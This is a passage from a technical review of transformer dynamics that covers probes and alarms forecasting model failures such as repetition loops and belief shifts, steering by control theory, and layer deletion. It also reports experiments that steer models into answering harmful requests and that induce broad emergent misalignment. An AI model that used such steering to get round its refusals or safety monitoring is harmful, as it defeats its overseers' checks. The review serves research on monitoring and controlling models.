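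A three-regime switching model predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma. The baselines reached 52% to 68% according to the results table, but 62% to 78% according to the text. The misleading prompts cause most of the shifts, so checking whether a conversation contains one might predict the final belief nearly as well, but none of the baselines does this. Carson and Reisizadeh also don't report a false-alarm rate or how many sentences before a shift the forecast becomes reliable.

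Even a well-fitted system of this kind can estimate the risk of a switch but not exactly when it will happen. If a language model in the factual regime has a 2% chance per sentence of switching to the misinformed one, the chance of a switch within ten sentences is 18%. If a misleading prompt raises the chance per sentence to 20%, the ten-sentence risk is 89%. An operator could base an alarm on that risk, but would have to fit the system separately for each language model. On general reasoning tasks, a system fitted to Llama-2-70B explained 73% of the variance in that model's next state on the same task, but 37% to 48% of the variance in Mistral-7B's.

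### Alarms scored against the onset

An operator could also forecast a model's behavior before it writes anything. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that probes on the prompt's vectors can predict refusals, successful jailbreaks and format errors, though longer outputs are harder to predict. Such a probe makes one forecast per prompt and doesn't indicate when a failure will begin.

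De Negri and colleagues introduced PREWARN, an evaluation protocol that tests the timing of warnings. They sampled ten responses per prompt from Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using 3,630 prompts and allowing up to 4,096 tokens per response. An AI judge marked where each repetition loop began, and human reviewers checked those marks in the test data. On test prompts from familiar sources, 3% to 9% of responses ended in a loop.

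The protocol then uses separate validation data to set the alarm threshold to the lowest value at which no more than a chosen share of healthy responses raise an alarm. It runs the monitor on the test responses and compares the first alarm in each with the onset of the failure. As a baseline, it calculates how well alarms at random positions would do under the same limit on false alarms.

De Negri and colleagues trained linear probes to respond from 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe reads the model's own vectors. An adapted probe also trains small low-rank updates to the layers below it, which requires a second pass through those layers. With a 5% budget, the shares of alarms that came before the onset, and the median time of the first alarm in tokens, were:

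| Model | Frozen probe | Adapted probe | Best untrained baseline | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% (172 before) | 72% (232 before) | 30% (148 after) | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% (137 before) | 58% (182 before) | 36% (262 after) | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% (108 after) | 39% (44 after) | 20% (192 after) | 17% |

The frozen probe gives early warning on two of the three models, but its usefulness depends on how often responses fail. In 1,000 Llama responses to such prompts, about 78 would loop. The probe would warn in time on about 46 of them and raise about 50 false alarms on healthy responses. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again, but less so if it ends the conversation. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the median first alarm came after the failure had begun on all three models.

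Scores for whole responses did not show these differences. Across Apertus's layers, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed above 0.96, but the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the probe flagged varied sevenfold. De Negri and colleagues also shuffled the token scores within each response. This can't change AUROC, which depends only on the highest score in each response, but at least 95% of first alarms then came before the onset. When they kept only the highest score in each response, that share fell to 1% or 2%.

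The probes also gave less early warning on programming and medical questions, which they had not seen in training. Among loops that set off an alarm, the frozen probes' first alarm came before the onset in 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. But their false-alarm rate also fell to 0.3%, although the threshold was set to allow 5%. On familiar sources, a threshold set to allow 1% false alarms produced similar shares of 43%, 18% and 8%. Much of the drop may therefore come from a threshold too strict for the new material, which recalibration could fix. The adapted probe's results varied more by subject. On Llama, 95% of its first alarms were early for programming questions and 2% for medical ones.

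Some of the early signal may reflect only how long the response is. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes also flag more tokens in longer healthy responses.

### Whether any of these monitors read clustering

None of PREWARN's six untrained baselines measures clustering or energy. One checks whether the response has reached the length limit, three count repeated words or phrases, and two measure the model's confidence. The probes don't measure clustering directly either, since each reads one token's vector at a time and can't compare it with the others. Their success on two models shows that the vectors contain some advance information about loops, but not that this information is related to clusters.

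Validation selected layer 15 for the frozen probes in Apertus and Llama and layer 5 in Mistral, out of layers 0 to 31. This is weak evidence against the turnpike version of the theory, in which the last layers are the most promising place for a monitor.

De Negri and colleagues describe a detector that is closer to the particle picture. The detector, from Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses attention statistics, and its average score crossed moderate thresholds before the loops began. Zhang and colleagues tested it on loops they provoked with adversarial prompts or questions with a missing premise, so it may not work on loops that arise naturally.

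A clustering measure would be easy to test in PREWARN, because the protocol only requires one score per token. The score could be the average cosine similarity among the last 256 tokens at some layer, their effective rank, or a forecast from the closest pair of clusters. The score would have to beat the phrase-counting baselines at the same false-alarm rate, since repeated words alone can raise cosine similarity.

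### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and their fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this slower recovery, called critical slowing down, as a warning sign that doesn't depend on what the system is made of.

The simplest example is a quantity x that returns toward zero while random noise disturbs it:

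$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The number a measures how much of a disturbance remains after one step. It is also the correlation between successive values. The variance of x is the noise variance divided by 1 − a², so all three warning signs rise together as a approaches 1:

| a | Steps until half a disturbance is gone | Variance, relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
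| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

*TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) explains that the same thing happens in continuous time when the dominant eigenvalue of the dynamics near the resting state approaches zero. The theory therefore predicts a warning when a slow change in conditions weakens the pull back to the current state, but not when a strong push, such as an adversarial prompt, moves the system out of a state that was still stable.

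*Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that abrupt transitions in its class of models never show slowing down. Some sudden jumps do, however. In the standard example dx/dt = r + x², the recovery rate is 2√(−r), which shrinks to zero as r rises to zero, the point past which the resting state vanishes. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and colleagues, 2019) describes systems in which the region around the current state gets narrower and steeper, so variance and correlation fall before the transition instead of rising. Evidence from other fields is also mixed. On epileptic seizures, *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (2024) cites one study that proposes slowing down as a marker of susceptibility and another that found no evidence of it before human seizures.

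Neither model of generation above predicts slowing down. In Johnson and Huo's formula, the margin between B and D shrinks with each output until it changes sign. No resting state loses its stability, so an operator who trusted the formula should watch the margin rather than its variance. In Carson and Reisizadeh's system, the strength of recovery is constant within each regime, and switches between regimes happen by chance.

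Nakaishi and colleagues found critical slowing down in a language model, but their result doesn't give operators a way to predict failures. They varied Pythia's sampling temperature and averaged over 10,000 texts at each setting. Near a temperature of 1, the frequencies of word classes took longer to settle than at higher or lower temperatures. Texts were repetitive below that point and incoherent above it. However, the operator chooses the temperature, and it normally stays fixed while the model writes. The operator also can't use an average over thousands of texts to predict which one will fail. De Negri and colleagues sampled at 0.7, which would be in the repetitive range if their models resemble Pythia, yet more than 90% of the responses on familiar sources didn't loop.

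No one seems to have published a demonstration of slowing down before a failure within a single response. One could look for it by inserting a repeated sentence at several points in a response and counting how many tokens the model needs to return to the predictions it makes without the insertion. The count would be a warning sign if it rose as a natural loop approached but did not rise in healthy responses of the same length. Each measurement would require running the model a second time from the point of insertion, so it would take far more compute than a linear probe.

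## Control calculations and steering experiments

### Pushing one token or the whole cluster

In the self-attention dynamics, a push to a whole cluster lasts longer than an equal push to one token. The calculation below estimates how much of each push remains. It is an inference from the equation, not a published result, and it assumes identity matrices, full attention, no feed-forward layers and 100 tokens that already form one tight cluster.

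Let yᵢ be token i's small displacement from the cluster's centre. Because the tokens nearly coincide, each one gives every token about the same attention weight, 1/n. The equation then reduces to

$$\dot y_i = \bar y - y_i, \qquad \bar y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j.$$

Every token moves toward the average displacement, which stays constant after a push because the terms on the right sum to zero over all tokens. If a push turns one token out of 100 by 10°, the whole cluster ends up 0.1° from where it was. If it turns all 100 tokens by 10°, the cluster keeps the full 10°. The gap between a single pushed token and the rest shrinks like e^(−t).

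With a causal mask, each token moves toward the average of the tokens up to its own position. The first token keeps its displacement and the others converge to it:

| Tokens turned by 10° | Final turn of the cluster, full attention | Final turn, causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.1° | 10° |
| Last token only | 0.1° | 0° |
| All except the first | 9.9° | 0° |
| All 100 | 10° | 10° |

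The masked result can take longer to appear. A push to every token except the first takes about six times as long to fade at token 100 as a push to token 100 alone, because token 100 puts only 1% of its attention on the first token and mostly follows the other displaced tokens.

An operator could also hold a token away from the cluster by steering it continuously. With full attention, keeping one token 10° away requires turning it by about another 10° per unit of depth time, because attention pulls it back at that rate.

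Some common steering methods add a vector at every token position, and others push the last token again at every layer. The effects of both kinds of push persist in this model, but both choices can be explained more simply. Each new token has to be steered when it appears, and the language model predicts the next word from the last token's vector.

Steering through the first token alone looks less promising in trained models. When that token is an attention sink, other tokens hardly move toward it, and its vector is so long that turning it by 10° would take a very large push.

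### The least-effort push for a cloud of tokens

A more ambitious plan is to choose where all the tokens should end up and calculate the smallest push that takes them there. Haider, Eldesoukey and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-field Token Steering*, set up this problem for the mean-field limit with independent noise. Each token obeys

$$dX_t = P_{X_t}\big(b_t[\rho_t](X_t) + u_t(X_t)\big)\,dt + \sqrt{\sigma}\,dB_t,$$

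where ρ_t is the distribution of tokens at depth t, b_t is attention's pull, u_t is the steering push and σ sets the noise. The push depends on depth and on a token's position, as a feed-forward layer's output does. The problem is to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma}\int_0^T\!\!\int \lVert u_t(x)\rVert^2\,\rho_t(x)\,dx\,dt$$

while carrying a given starting distribution to a given target. Q, K and V can be any matrices that change continuously with depth, so the method doesn't need the symmetric weights on which the energy argument depends.

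Without attention, this is a Schrödinger bridge. In 1931 Schrödinger asked how a cloud of randomly moving particles most probably got from one observed distribution to another. The solution with attention has the same form:

$$u_t^*(x) = \sigma\,\nabla\log\varphi_t(x), \qquad \rho_t^*(x) = \varphi_t(x)\,\hat\varphi_t(x).$$

Roughly, φ is larger at positions from which a token can more easily help the cloud reach its target, and the push points uphill on log φ. The function φ solves an equation that runs backward from the last layer,

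$$\partial_t\varphi_t + \langle\nabla\varphi_t,\, P_x b_t\rangle + \frac{\sigma}{2}\Delta\varphi_t = -q_t\,\varphi_t,$$

and its partner φ̂ solves a similar equation that runs forward from the first. The term q_t accounts for the fact that moving one token changes attention's pull on all the others. Both b_t and q_t depend on the solution itself, which makes the equations nonlinear. Haider and colleagues solve them with two nested loops:

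1. Guess how the distribution moves through the layers, and calculate attention's pull for that guess.
2. Integrate φ backward, then set φ̂ at the first layer so that the product of the two matches the starting distribution.
3. Integrate φ̂ forward, then reset φ at the last layer so that the product matches the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both functions settle. Then average the old and new distributions and return to step 1.

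They tested the method on a circle and on an ordinary sphere, with β = 5 and a depth of 1. In each test, the tokens began in one group and had to end in two. The algorithm converged, and the final distribution matched the target. Simulated tokens (200 on the circle and 160 on the sphere) followed the calculated distribution.

Attention opposed the steering only weakly in these tests. The value matrix on the circle can produce a push of at most 0.40, so attention could turn a token by no more than about 23° over the run. Steering had to move the groups by about 120°, and the noise alone would typically have moved a token by about 40°. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can reach a target, but not that it can overcome strong clustering. Haider and colleagues have not proved that the algorithm always converges, and they leave finite numbers of tokens, separate layers and multiple heads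 to future work.

### Why a target distribution is not a target behaviour

An operator wants a truthful answer or a refusal, and nobody knows which distribution of tokens would produce one. The distribution also omits which vector belongs to which token, and the model predicts the next word from the last token's final vector. If the last token and an earlier one exchange final vectors, the distribution stays the same, but the model may predict a different word. In a context of 1,000 tokens, 99.9% of the distribution could match the target while the last token has the wrong vector.

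One could record the target distribution from texts that show the desired behaviour, but steering towards it might not produce that behaviour. Ye and colleagues got weak steering from vectors recorded on finished answers. Their best vectors came from texts that combined an instruction with worked examples and stopped just before the model would produce the behaviour.

The computation also doesn't scale to high dimensions. Haider and colleagues used 150 grid points for the circle and 2,048 for the sphere. In 4,096 dimensions, a grid with only 10 points per coordinate would need 10⁴⁰⁹⁵ points, and each step requires integrals over pairs of them. Researchers in generative AI often approximate ordinary Schrödinger bridges with neural networks instead of grids. That might help here too, but someone would still have to choose the target.

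### Steering a few averages

Goncharova, Pogodaev and Staritsyn (2026), in *Local Projected Controllability of Nonlocal Continuity Equations*, study a weaker form of control. They choose a few numbers that summarize the distribution, such as the coordinates of the average token, and ask whether the available pushes can move those numbers to every nearby value.

Let g be the list of N chosen numbers and L_j g the rate at which push j changes them. The answer is yes if these rates, together with those produced by commutators such as

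$$[L_i, L_j] = L_iL_j - L_jL_i,$$

span all N dimensions. A commutator describes what remains after applying push i, then push j, then undoing i and undoing j. If the order of the pushes matters, the tokens don't return exactly to where they started.

Their example has two tokens, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two controls. The first control shifts both tokens to the right. The second takes each token's attention output (a, b) and pushes the token by (0, a − b). At the start, the second control raises one token as much as it lowers the other, so the average does not change. Once both tokens have shifted right by a small ε, the two pushes no longer cancel, and the second control moves the average up at a rate of 1.39ε. A cycle of four moves, each lasting ε, therefore shifts the average vertically by about 1.39ε². For ε = 0.1, the shift is about 0.014 after 0.4 units of depth time. Combinations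 that need more nested commutators produce even smaller shifts.

The cycle requires running the attention push backward. The theorem allows this, but attention in a real transformer always runs forward, whether or not an operator is steering. The theorem also guarantees movement only within some neighbourhood of the numbers' current values, and it doesn't specify how large that neighbourhood is.

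Goncharova and colleagues describe an obstruction that may be the most useful part for an operator. If tokens act on one another with equal and opposite forces that depend only on their separation, no choice of force strengths can move the average token. The same cancellation explains why attention couldn't undo the average push in the calculation for a tight cluster. Trained attention doesn't have this symmetry, so the average can change.

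### Optimal control on a real model

Engineers can avoid both the grid and the idealized weights by linearizing a trained model. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, steer only the vector z_k of the last token, at every layer k:

$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k.$$

Here φ_k is the whole trained layer, including its feed-forward network. Its Jacobian A_k is the matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input change its output. Near a reference path, a deviation δz therefore grows or shrinks according to

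$$\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k.$$

A-LQR applies the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control theory since 1960. The regulator minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared pushes. It calculates the pushes backward from the last layer, so the calculation of each push includes what later layers will do to it.

The deviation that matters is the distance from a target along one direction. Skifstad and colleagues let v_k be the unit vector along the usual average difference between contrasting texts at layer k. The push is then

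$$u_k = \big(s_k^* - v_k^\top z_k\big)\,K_k v_k,$$

where s*_k is the target value and K_k is the matrix that the regulator computes. The further a token is from its target, the larger the push. An engineer can compute K_k v_k in advance, so steering takes only one inner product and one vector addition per layer.

If every layer shrinks a deviation to 80% of its size and only the value after the last layer counts, the regulator makes each push proportional to the fraction of it that will survive. A push ten layers before the end is then 11% as large as a push at the end. If layers amplified deviations, the regulator would push mostly in the early layers. In the turnpike model, early pushes fade by assumption, whereas A-LQR measures what each layer does to them.

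The method depends on a layer's Jacobian being similar for different texts, because computing new Jacobians for every token would be far too slow. In Gemma-2-2B, the main directions of the Jacobians had a similarity of up to about 0.8 in early and late layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the middle layers it was around 0.5, even for prompts about the same concept. Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on the steering error. It held in ten test runs, but its constants come from sampled runs, so it is not guaranteed to hold for every prompt.

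They compared A-LQR with a simpler controller that uses the same targets but doesn't model later layers:

| Model | Toxic outputs: unsteered, simple, A-LQR | Truthfulness score: unsteered, simple, A-LQR | MMLU before and after A-LQR truthfulness steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.2%, 0.8%, 0.2% | 48.6, 58.3, 67.8 | 51.9, 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1%, 0.7%, 0.1% | 46.2, 63.0, 63.6 | 64.7, 65.0 |
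| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.3%, 0.6%, 0.1% | 53.2, 61.5, 76.3 | 78.8, 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.7%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 55.3, 78.5, 84.7 | 82.8, 75.4 |

The truthfulness score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Modelling the later layers raised this score a lot on Qwen-2.5-14B but barely changed it on Llama-3-8B. As truthfulness rose on the two Qwen models, their scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by about seven points. Toxicity steering left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

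A-LQR needs the model's weights, contrasting texts and some tuning, while the mean-field method needs a starting distribution, a target distribution and a solution in every dimension. The larger difference is that A-LQR treats the other tokens as a fixed background, so it does not use the attraction between tokens. A-LQR has still steered real models successfully, which the mean-field method has not.

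### What a push changes inside the model

A push to a token can spread through attention by changing the attention weights or by changing the values that tokens pass on. Near a tight cluster, only the change in values matters to first order, so the calculation for 100 tokens used fixed weights.

Something similar seems to hold for refusal in trained models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B toward refusing harmless requests and toward answering harmful ones. At each new token they ran the model without steering, stored its attention weights, and then ran it with steering but with the stored weights put back at every layer. This lowered steering success by 3 to 15 percentage points (8.8 on average). When they froze the values instead, success fell by 47 to 96 points (64 on average).

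Feed-forward layers matter too. Removing the steering vector from their inputs caused an average drop of 45 points, about the same as the 47-point drop from removing it directly from the inputs to the value matrices.

When the attention weights are fixed, attention is a linear map of the values. The result therefore supports linear models of steering, such as A-LQR, more than the particle model, in which the push passes through an identity value matrix and no feed-forward layers. Cheng and colleagues studied only one behaviour and one steering layer per model, so other behaviours may depend more on the attention weights.

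They also found that a steering vector's direction is a poor guide to how it works. Vectors from three different training methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they acted through largely the same connections. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

Effective steering vectors can be far larger than the small displacements that linear calculations assume. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers. They then tried to restore the correct behaviour by steering the last token. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors only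 as long as the natural difference had almost no effect.

Replacing the last token's vector at one layer with the vector from the correct prompt also failed, producing less than 2% of the improvement from replacing it at that layer and all later ones. This fits the one-token calculation, in which the other tokens undo the change. But the result can also be explained without clustering, because the later layers attend to the shuffled examples again, and those examples still give the wrong answers.

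A second experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that editing one token can have a lasting effect. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to write down the state of a small puzzle after each move, then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state. Edits of the same kind in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. In one version of the puzzle, about 86% of the next three states still followed the edit. The identity-weight model would predict that the edit's influence eventually disappears, because the edited token was not the first, but the Qwen model had been trained to use the edited information at later tokens.

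### Side effects of steering

Steering can also act on attention weights by design. Query steering adds a vector r to a head's queries, which changes the score that token i gives token j by

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d'}}\,\langle r, k_j\rangle,$$

where λ is the strength, k_j is token j's key and d′ is the dimension of the head. The softmax ignores any change that is the same for every j, so steering works only by favouring some keys over others.

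Steering can draw attention away from the tokens that the model needs. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens typically receive 80% of a head's attention. If steering raises the scores of all the other tokens by 2 relative to these top tokens, the share going to the top tokens falls from 80% to 35%. In one example, a steered model said that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

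Luo and colleagues found that query steering reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics from 75% to 23%, on average across their steering tasks. They then removed the parts of each steering vector that most strongly shift attention away from the important tokens, but only in the 20% of heads most at risk. Accuracy recovered to 67%, while the truthfulness score stayed at about 66, compared with 46 without steering. In a context of 16,000 tokens, the model found a hidden fact 98% of the time without steering, 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with the corrected version.

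These results don't conflict with the refusal study, because query steering can act only through the attention weights. They also give operators a quantity to monitor during steering, the share of attention that stays on the tokens the unsteered model relied on. Luo and colleagues didn't measure whether spreading attention more evenly also makes tokens cluster, as the idealized model often predicts.

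Steering can also change behaviour far beyond its target. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They measured how the fine-tuning changed the model's vectors on coding requests, then added the average change to the original model's vectors. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety tests, including categories unrelated to code. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects.

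Harmful answers became more common as the steering strength rose, then declined at higher strengths as the text became incoherent. An operator who tested only very high strengths could therefore wrongly conclude that the vector was safe. The effect was generally strongest in middle-to-late layers. None of this follows from the geometry of clusters, which gives no way to tell in advance which other behaviours share a direction with the intended one.

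### Which layers a model can do without

Experiments that delete layers partly test the turnpike model's plateau and late escape. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely affected predictions.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but changing the first layer was disastrous. Swapping the last two layers was also disastrous in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

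Much larger deletions are possible with a little fine-tuning afterwards. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of neighbouring layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. MMLU scores stayed nearly flat until about 20% of the layers were gone in Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45% to 55% in Llama-2 models. Scores then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The deeper layers were usually the easiest to remove, except for the last one, which changed the vectors a lot.

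A long quiet stretch and an important last layer resemble the predicted plateau and escape. Lad and colleagues also found that feed-forward outputs grow with depth and are largest in the final layers. But token vectors tend to grow too, so larger outputs don't necessarily change their direction more.

Other findings fit the turnpike model poorly. If the middle layers only held tokens in a cluster, removing some of those layers should not hurt performance on any task. But as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers from Llama-2-70B, its scores on school mathematics and common-sense reasoning fell. Lad and colleagues cite probing experiments in which the early and middle layers build up information about places and times. In their own measurements, intermediate predictions began to approach the final one about halfway through the network, whereas the simulated escape took only the last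 five to eight units of depth time.

Residual connections explain the tolerance more simply. If each layer adds only a small correction to a vector, removing one layer or swapping two makes little difference, whether or not the tokens have clustered. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared eight models and found that those with a lower effective depth relative to their number of layers could lose more layers. The paper calls this result suggestive, and the relationship was weaker when the loss was measured as a fraction of layers instead of a number.

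A layer that a model can do without may still be a good place to steer. Deleting a layer tests whether the model needs that layer's contribution, but the effect of steering also depends on how later layers transform the change. In the refusal study, the best vectors came from layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B. These layers are all near the middle, where the turnpike model predicts that attention would undo most of a change before the output.

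A search for the most effective vector selected those layers, so the choice depended on both the vector's quality and how much of the push survived. A fairer test would turn the tokens by the same angle in the same behavioural direction at every layer, and measure how much of the turn remains at the output. Running this test once on a single token and once on all tokens would also check the prediction that the two results differ by a factor of about n under full attention.
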